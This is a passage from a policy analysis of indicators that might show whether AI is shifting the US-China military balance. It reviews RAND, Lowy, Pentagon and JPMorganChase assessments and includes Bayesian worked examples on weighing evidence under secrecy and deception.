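Roads and mountains reduce the area that a state has to search, although tunnels and decoys make the search harder. Outsiders can use commercial satellite schedules to roughly estimate how often a state could look, but not whether its software can distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

Analysts can also watch whether a government builds more missile launchers, uses more decoys or prepares to fire on warning of an attack, as it might if it feared a rival could find its launchers. Culver expects China's nuclear arsenal to grow fivefold by 2035, which would be consistent with that fear. But RAND found in 2017 that Chinese strategists were especially worried about American missile defences and fast conventional strikes, so China had reasons to expand its arsenal before modern AI.

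### How the indicators compare

These ratings are rough judgements. None of the indicators does well in every column.

| Indicator | Warning time | Visible to outsiders? | Hard to fake? | Would it look different without a shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster weapons research | Years | Barely | Fairly | Probably |
| AI's share of budgets | Years | Partly | No | Not much |
| AI in routine operations | Years | Partly | No | Only if units also test without AI |
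| Autonomous weapons | Months to years | Partly | Fairly | Somewhat |
| Production rates | Years | Mostly | Yes | Not much |
| Doctrine and exercises | Years | Partly | Yes, if the change is costly | Yes |
| Exchange ratios in combat | Little or none | Partly | Fairly | Yes |
| Finding submarines and missiles | Unknown | Hardly at all | Fairly | Yes |

Production rates are the easiest indicator to observe but show little about AI. A country's ability to find submarines would show the most about whether it has a decisive advantage, but is the hardest to observe. Doctrine and exercises are the best compromise, provided the opposing force in the exercises is free to fight back.

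### Who already tracks the balance?

The most detailed public attempt to measure such a shift is RAND's *U.S.-China Military Scorecard* from 2015. RAND wrote it for the US Air Force, partly because most earlier work had only counted equipment or discussed single weapons. It compared the two countries in ten areas of warfare in 1996, 2003 and 2010, with a projection for 2017. It used one scenario around Taiwan and another around the Spratly Islands, which are much farther from the Chinese mainland.

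RAND found that China was far behind the United States in total capability but did not need to match it overall to challenge it close to China's coast. The American advantage was larger around the Spratlys, a difference that a single national score would have hidden.

RAND's *Key Changes in U.S. and Chinese Military Capabilities, 2017–2024* extends the scorecard's comparison to 2024. That is before the 2026 war with Iran and before most of the Pentagon's users of commercial AI gained access to it, so the comparison is more useful as a baseline for judging AI's later effects than as a measure of them.

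Experts who agree on many of the facts can still disagree about the balance. In the Brookings exchange, Jones thinks China would probably have the advantage near its coast, or could at least make fighting there unbearable for the United States. O'Hanlon thinks China is "not even close to parity" overall, although he considers a blockade of Taiwan too close to call. They disagree partly because Jones is describing a war near China, while O'Hanlon is mostly comparing the two countries' armed forces as a whole.

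Broader indexes are even easier to misread. *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* (Ng, 2026) reports that the American lead in the Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index fell from 6.7 points in 2025 to 5.3 in 2026, the smallest since the index began in 2018. Despite the headline, the index measures overall power, including diplomatic influence. Lowy's researchers attributed the change more to American mistakes than to Chinese advances.

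The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, most recently *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), is the main official record of Chinese military power. Readers can compare its judgements from year to year, but it covers mainly one side, and the Pentagon is also asking Congress for money to compete with China.

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) offers a framework of leading indicators for the wider AI competition. It comes from the bank's Center for Geopolitics, which advises corporate clients, and covers seven areas:

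- policy
- hardware
- models and software
- finance
- social and economic effects
- energy
- military and security

The framework's main strength is that it includes slow changes, such as growth in the electricity supply, that may affect AI years before the effect appears in a benchmark. In May 2026 the bank's analysts concluded that AI had not yet produced a decisive, observable shift in the military balance. They thought it was giving armed forces smaller advantages in intelligence, logistics and decision-making, and that these advantages could add up over time.

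The framework is much weaker as a guide to who would win a war. Its ratings are the analysts' qualitative judgements, without probabilities. The military watchlist covers data centres in space, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the spread of civilian technology with military uses. A company deciding where to invest may need to know about all of these, but none would show whether China could capture Taipei.

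*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), proposed in Congress in June, would have created a more specialised monitor, a Pentagon cell to track progress towards AGI by China and other adversaries. The cell would have worked with the intelligence agencies, kept a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes with estimated timelines, and produced a classified assessment at least once a year. The Pentagon would also have had to define several levels of AGI, taking into account abilities such as military research and improving AI itself.

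The cell could have filled an important gap, because public tests of Chinese models reveal little about secret military ones. But it would have watched only adversaries, so someone would still have had to compare its findings with American forces' capabilities and pace of AI adoption to judge the balance.

It isn't clear whether the House adopted the amendment. In July, Basumallik and colleagues reported that the draft defence bills for 2027 included provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities, but they did not mention Harrigan's proposal. The steering committee that Congress has already required has some of the same duties but no permanent team of analysts.

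### How one observation should change a forecast

A forecaster can decide in advance how much weight to give an indicator. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that by 2035 AI will change the likely outcome of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The indicator is a series of unscripted military exercises, finished by the end of 2029, in which a force with AI clearly beats an otherwise equal force without it.

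The forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of seeing that result if the shift is coming, and a 15 per cent chance if it is not. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

new probability = (0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 63 per cent

The result more than doubles the forecaster's probability because it is four times as likely if the shift is coming. The same rule shows how much other evidence should count:

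| What the forecaster learns by the end of 2029 | Chance if the shift is coming | Chance if it is not | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The force with AI clearly wins | 60% | 15% | 63% |
| The force with AI does not clearly win | 40% | 85% | 17% |
| The number of military AI users doubles | 95% | 85% | 32% |

The doubling of users hardly changes the forecast, however impressive the number looks, because it would probably happen anyway.

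A second piece of evidence as strong as the exercises would raise the probability from 63 to 87 per cent, but only if it were independent. A forecaster who treated a general's speech praising the same exercises as new evidence would be counting one result twice.

Two people who start far apart may also need several good indicators before they agree. After the exercises, someone who began at 10 per cent would move to 31 per cent and someone who began at 70 per cent would move to 90, leaving them still about 60 points apart. After three independent results of the same strength, they would be at 88 and 99 per cent. They would have to agree beforehand on how likely each result was, or the sceptic could dismiss every success as something that would have happened anyway.

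### Secrecy, deception and surprise

A lack of reported successes is weaker evidence if governments may keep them secret. If there is an even chance that a government would hide a successful exercise, and none has been reported by the end of 2029, the forecaster's probability should fall from 30 per cent to 24 per cent. It should fall to 17 per cent if the government would hide nothing, and stay at 30 per cent if it would hide every success.

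Deception similarly weakens the evidence from an announced success. Suppose the organisers stage a victory one time in four when the force with AI does not clearly win. The chance of an announced success then rises to 70 per cent if the shift is coming and about 36 per cent if it is not, so the announcement raises the probability of a shift to only 45 per cent, instead of 63. Letting allied observers choose the opposing force's tactics would make a victory much harder to stage.

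Governments have reasons both to exaggerate their military strength and to hide it. According to a well-known Cold War story, the Soviet air force made its bomber fleet look much larger than it was by flying the same planes over Moscow more than once during a 1955 display. A state with a new way to find submarines would hide it, because a rival that knew could start working on countermeasures. Public displays are therefore more likely to exaggerate ordinary weapons, and the most important advances may leave almost no public evidence.

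JPMorganChase points to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model surprised many people in January 2025. The release revealed that Chinese developers were already much closer to American ones than many analysts had thought. But DeepSeek released R1 because it wanted people to use it, and the PLA has no similar reason to release a cyberweapon.

A shift in the balance might become visible only in war. The Department of Defense's 2025 report describes how a Chinese cyber campaign known as Volt Typhoon gained access to critical infrastructure in the United States. Investigators found this access, but Americans cannot know how much remains hidden, and China cannot be sure its access would still work on the first day of a war.

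Each government may also misjudge its own forces. Culver thinks corruption may have damaged some Chinese weapons and reduced Chinese leaders' confidence in the PLA. American commanders have more combat experience, but none of it against an opponent like China. If AI gives one side an advantage that neither has tested, both could enter a crisis believing they would win.
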